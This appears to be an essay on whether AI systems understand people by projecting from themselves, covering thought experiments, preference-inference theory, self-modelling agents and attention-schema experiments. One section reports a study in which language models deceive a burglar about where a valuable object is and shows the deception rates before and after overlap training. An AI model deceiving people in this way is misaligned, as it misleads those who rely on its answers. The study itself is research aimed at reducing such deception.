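The introspecting machine correctly predicts that Ines will take the shortest route and put the heaviest crates at the bottom of the stack, because it would do the same. But it would still be moving 100 crates an hour at the end of the day, so it predicts 100 for her eighth hour, when she moves only 70. Telling it that she is tired doesn't help, because imagining being tired doesn't change how it would work. It can explain why she slowed down only with reasons that would apply to itself, such as a low battery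 or an order to leave some crates for the next shift.

The machine with the records predicts 70 crates for the eighth hour without a model of fatigue. It fails in situations the records don't cover. Suppose the company buys a frame that takes the weight of the crates off workers' backs. Anyone who has had a sore back would expect Ines to slow down less, but the machine has no records of shifts with the frame, so it still predicts 70.

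Broader records could solve this. If they also covered people climbing stairs, digging gardens and cycling uphill, the machine might learn that people slow down in proportion to the effort they have made, and it could then predict what the frame will do. It would have learned about a dimension of human minds that it lacks, much as researchers learned to predict bats' behaviour without being able to echolocate.

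The records could still mislead the machine, but not into assuming that Ines is like it. If they came mostly from men in their twenties and Ines is 60, the machine would expect her to work like a young man.

Language models are more like the machine with the records, with the added advantage that many people have written about being tired. A supervisor who has only ever managed people is more like the introspecting machine and might expect a robot to slow down by evening. The supervisor could learn otherwise by watching one shift, but if the introspecting machine learned from what it saw, it would no longer be predicting by introspection alone. The third premise is true of that machine only because the thought experiment stipulates it.

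### Where the differences lie

Training on human text makes a language model similar to people in some respects but not in others. GPT-4o, for example, interprets choices much as people do but doesn't choose as they do. The second premise can therefore be false for one prediction and true for another.

Soares would reply that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. If people model others and themselves in the same format, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause something like pain in the person imagining it. An AI system might perform the functions of pain with several separate parts, none of which it also uses to represent people. Soares claims only that a mind built differently may learn something different from the same training, not that it could never have empathy.

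*The Pain Axis* (2026) offers some evidence of such a separation. It identified a direction in language models' internal activity that responds to descriptions of harm to the model, and much less to descriptions of a user's suffering. The gap was 1.03 on the paper's scale, compared with −0.44 to 0.30 for simpler numerical representations of the same texts, which mostly reflect wording. Being addressed as "you" can't be the whole explanation, because praise and compassion aimed at the model scored −0.03 on average, compared with 0.43 for harm. This suggests that the models don't use their representation of harm to themselves to understand users' suffering, though they may still understand it through another representation.

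Similarity in some respects can mislead people into expecting it in others. Someone who finds that a chatbot shares their sense of humour may assume it also shares their attitude to risk.

The size of the difference also depends on which AI system people are predicting. When people predicted how generous a chatbot would be, their guess was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini and far too low for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the same question, then, the second premise was false for one chatbot and true for the other.

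### What data can correct

The third premise looks the weakest, because both people and machines can learn from their mistakes. Further training on human behaviour has brought language models' predictions closer to what people do. People can ask a chatbot a question, see what it does and try again.

People, however, have been slow to correct their mistakes, and what they learn may not last. Many of those who worked with the AI called Morgan still misused it after long practice. A user who has learned how one model behaves may have to start again when the developer replaces it. Asking the system about itself is also less reliable than asking a person, who can at least be expected to know who they are. When Lehr and colleagues asked language models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0.

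For an AI system that predicts people, there is a deeper difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those preferences into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. If π is the behaviour, then

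*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only a person's behaviour (π) and has to work out both their reward function (*R*) and the planner (*p*) that turns it into behaviour. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. So the observer can't use behaviour to rule out any set of preferences unless they already know something about how the person plans.

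Suppose a machine knew exactly what Ines would do in every situation at work. It could still explain her behaviour in several ways:

- She wants to earn money and protect her back, and balances the two sensibly.
- She wants to be poor and in pain, and always does what serves those aims worst.
- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing.

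Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify choosing the first explanation, though most people would choose it because the others seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the one where Ines seeks pain only requires reversing the sign of both her preferences and her planning, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants whatever she does, are close to the shortest possible, because they contain hardly more than the information any explanation needs to reproduce her behaviour.

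The sensible explanation also has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to make any chosen explanation short.

A machine can still predict what Ines will do in familiar situations, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour there. But to help her, it needs to know which explanation is right. If she slows down to protect her back, it should bring her a chair. If she slows down because her attention wanders, she might prefer a reminder. If the machine assumes nothing about how she plans, any policy it follows could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

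The result also matters for prediction when data are scarce. People often infer what someone wants in order to predict what that person will do in a new situation. Explanations that give the same predictions for every recorded shift can give different ones for a shift with the lifting frame.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable preference or a lapse, which they haven't learned from observation alone.

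One's own mind is an obvious source of assumptions about how other people plan. If I assume that Ines plans roughly as I do, I can infer from her slowing down that she is tired, because that is why I would slow down. Projection may therefore be part of how people learn about others' wishes from their behaviour, as well as a source of errors that behaviour can correct.

An AI system could instead learn from human writing how people explain each other's actions. It could also ask Ines what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and the system has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. These assumptions are reasonable, and the system doesn't have to resemble her to make them, but it can't derive them from the data.

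### Agents that assume likeness

Some researchers have built the assumption of likeness into their systems. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play games in which each player has a hidden goal. An agent chooses its moves with a neural network that takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its guess at the other player's goal. To improve that guess, it runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guessed goal to make the network as likely as possible to choose the move that player just made.

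In one game, two agents collected coins of three colours on a grid. Each had a secret colour, and both gained from coins in either of their colours but lost from coins in the third. Agents that modelled their partner on themselves collected many more coins in their partner's colour than harmful coins. Agents that had instead learned to predict their partner's moves were right about half the time, but still collected as many harmful coins as coins in their partner's colour. In a competitive game, the self-modelling agents beat three other designs 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Across the games, they settled on the right goal for the other player in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

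These agents fully satisfy the argument's first premise, but they still predicted well because the second premise was mostly false. The players had learned the same games and could make the same moves. In terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the agent assumed that the other player's planner was the same as its own, so it only had to infer the goal.

The self-modelling agents had a smaller advantage in a third game, in which one player had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. An agent could interpret its partner only if it had learned to play both roles itself. With a partner of a different kind, it would probably mistake other differences for a difference in goals, the only difference it can represent. If the partner walked past a blue coin because it avoided walls, the agent would conclude that the partner didn't want blue coins. Raileanu and colleagues left partners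 who are not "just like the self" to future work.

### Training a model to treat others as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to make language models more honest by making them represent themselves and others more similarly. In their test, a model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. The model knows which room holds an expensive object and wants to steal it. Bob asks where the object is, and pointing him to the other room counts as deception.

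The training used pairs of short sentences, one about the model suggesting a room to itself and one about a room for Bob. The researchers adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two sentences. They never specified which room it should recommend. A model that treats Bob as itself should send him to the object, because that is where it would send itself.

This could also have made the models worse at understanding Bob. To test this, the researchers added a scene in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. Before the training, all three models had answered this correctly every time.

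| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Correct about Bob's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. After the training, they nearly stopped deceiving Bob but could still tell his beliefs from their own. The largest model made mistakes about one time in 20, which may mean that the training caused a little projection. The belief question was easy, though, and harder ones might reveal more.

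The effect didn't always carry over to new situations. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral-7B still deceived 99.7 per cent of the time. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right internal representations of self and other.

On the forum LessWrong, co-author Michael Vaiana acknowledged that the team had not shown robust generalisation across kinds of behaviour. He wrote that complete overlap would destroy a model's abilities, so the aim is to create overlap only where it prevents dangerous deception. He was also surprised that the models came to favour the honest answer. Because the training pushes the two representations towards each other, he had expected the models to choose each room equally often. A critic attributed the result to the honest answer being more obvious.

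That symmetry matters for one extension that Carauleanu and colleagues propose, which is to increase the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. This would be useful if the model's preferences moved towards the user's. But if its picture of the user's preferences moved towards its own, it would have learned to project. The training measure would improve equally either way, so researchers would have to check the model's predictions against what users want.

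### Whether awareness would help

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that machines need something like awareness to deal well with people. In his theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, an attention schema, and people say they are aware because of what this model contains. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, he proposed building a machine that attributes awareness to itself and to people, and uses this to predict what they will do. He wrote that socially competent AI may be impossible without this.

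In a later essay quoted by Futurism, Graziano goes further, calling consciousness "part of the tool kit" that made humans empathetic and warning that people would be sociopaths without it. PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a podcast summary, reports that he thinks conscious AI is probably safer than AI without consciousness.

If Graziano is right, a machine without awareness lacks the normal means of understanding people, but it needn't misjudge them. The machine with the records had no awareness and predicted Ines's slowdown correctly. Awareness also wouldn't make a machine's self like a person's, so the introspecting machine could be fully aware and still get the prediction wrong, because it has never been tired.

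Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary results in which artificial agents did best when they had a form of attention schema. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, then tested whether such a schema helps one network judge another's attention. They trained some image-recognition networks to also predict their own attention. Each network then learned to tell genuine records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

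| | Judging a network with a schema | Judging a network without one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judge has no schema | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema improved a network's judgments of another network by about 10 percentage points when the other network also had one, and by less than 2 when it didn't. This would be expected if a self-model helps mainly with similar minds. But networks without a schema were hard for any judge to read, which left little room for improvement.

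The schema's largest effect was to make a network easier for others to judge. Farrell and colleagues found the same when pairs of networks coloured in a picture together, earning points for new areas and losing them for overlap. Pairs scored highest when both networks had a schema. But in mixed pairs, the network without a schema seemed to learn where its partner would colour next. The network with the schema coloured only a few pixels at a time, apparently because it couldn't predict its partner.

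Better cooperation therefore doesn't prove better understanding. Soares lists being easy for others to read as one of several ways to get the benefits of kindness without being kind. The networks in these experiments were also tiny and judged only each other, and their attention works quite differently from a person's. If the result did carry over, a self-model would help people predict an AI system more than it would help the system predict people.
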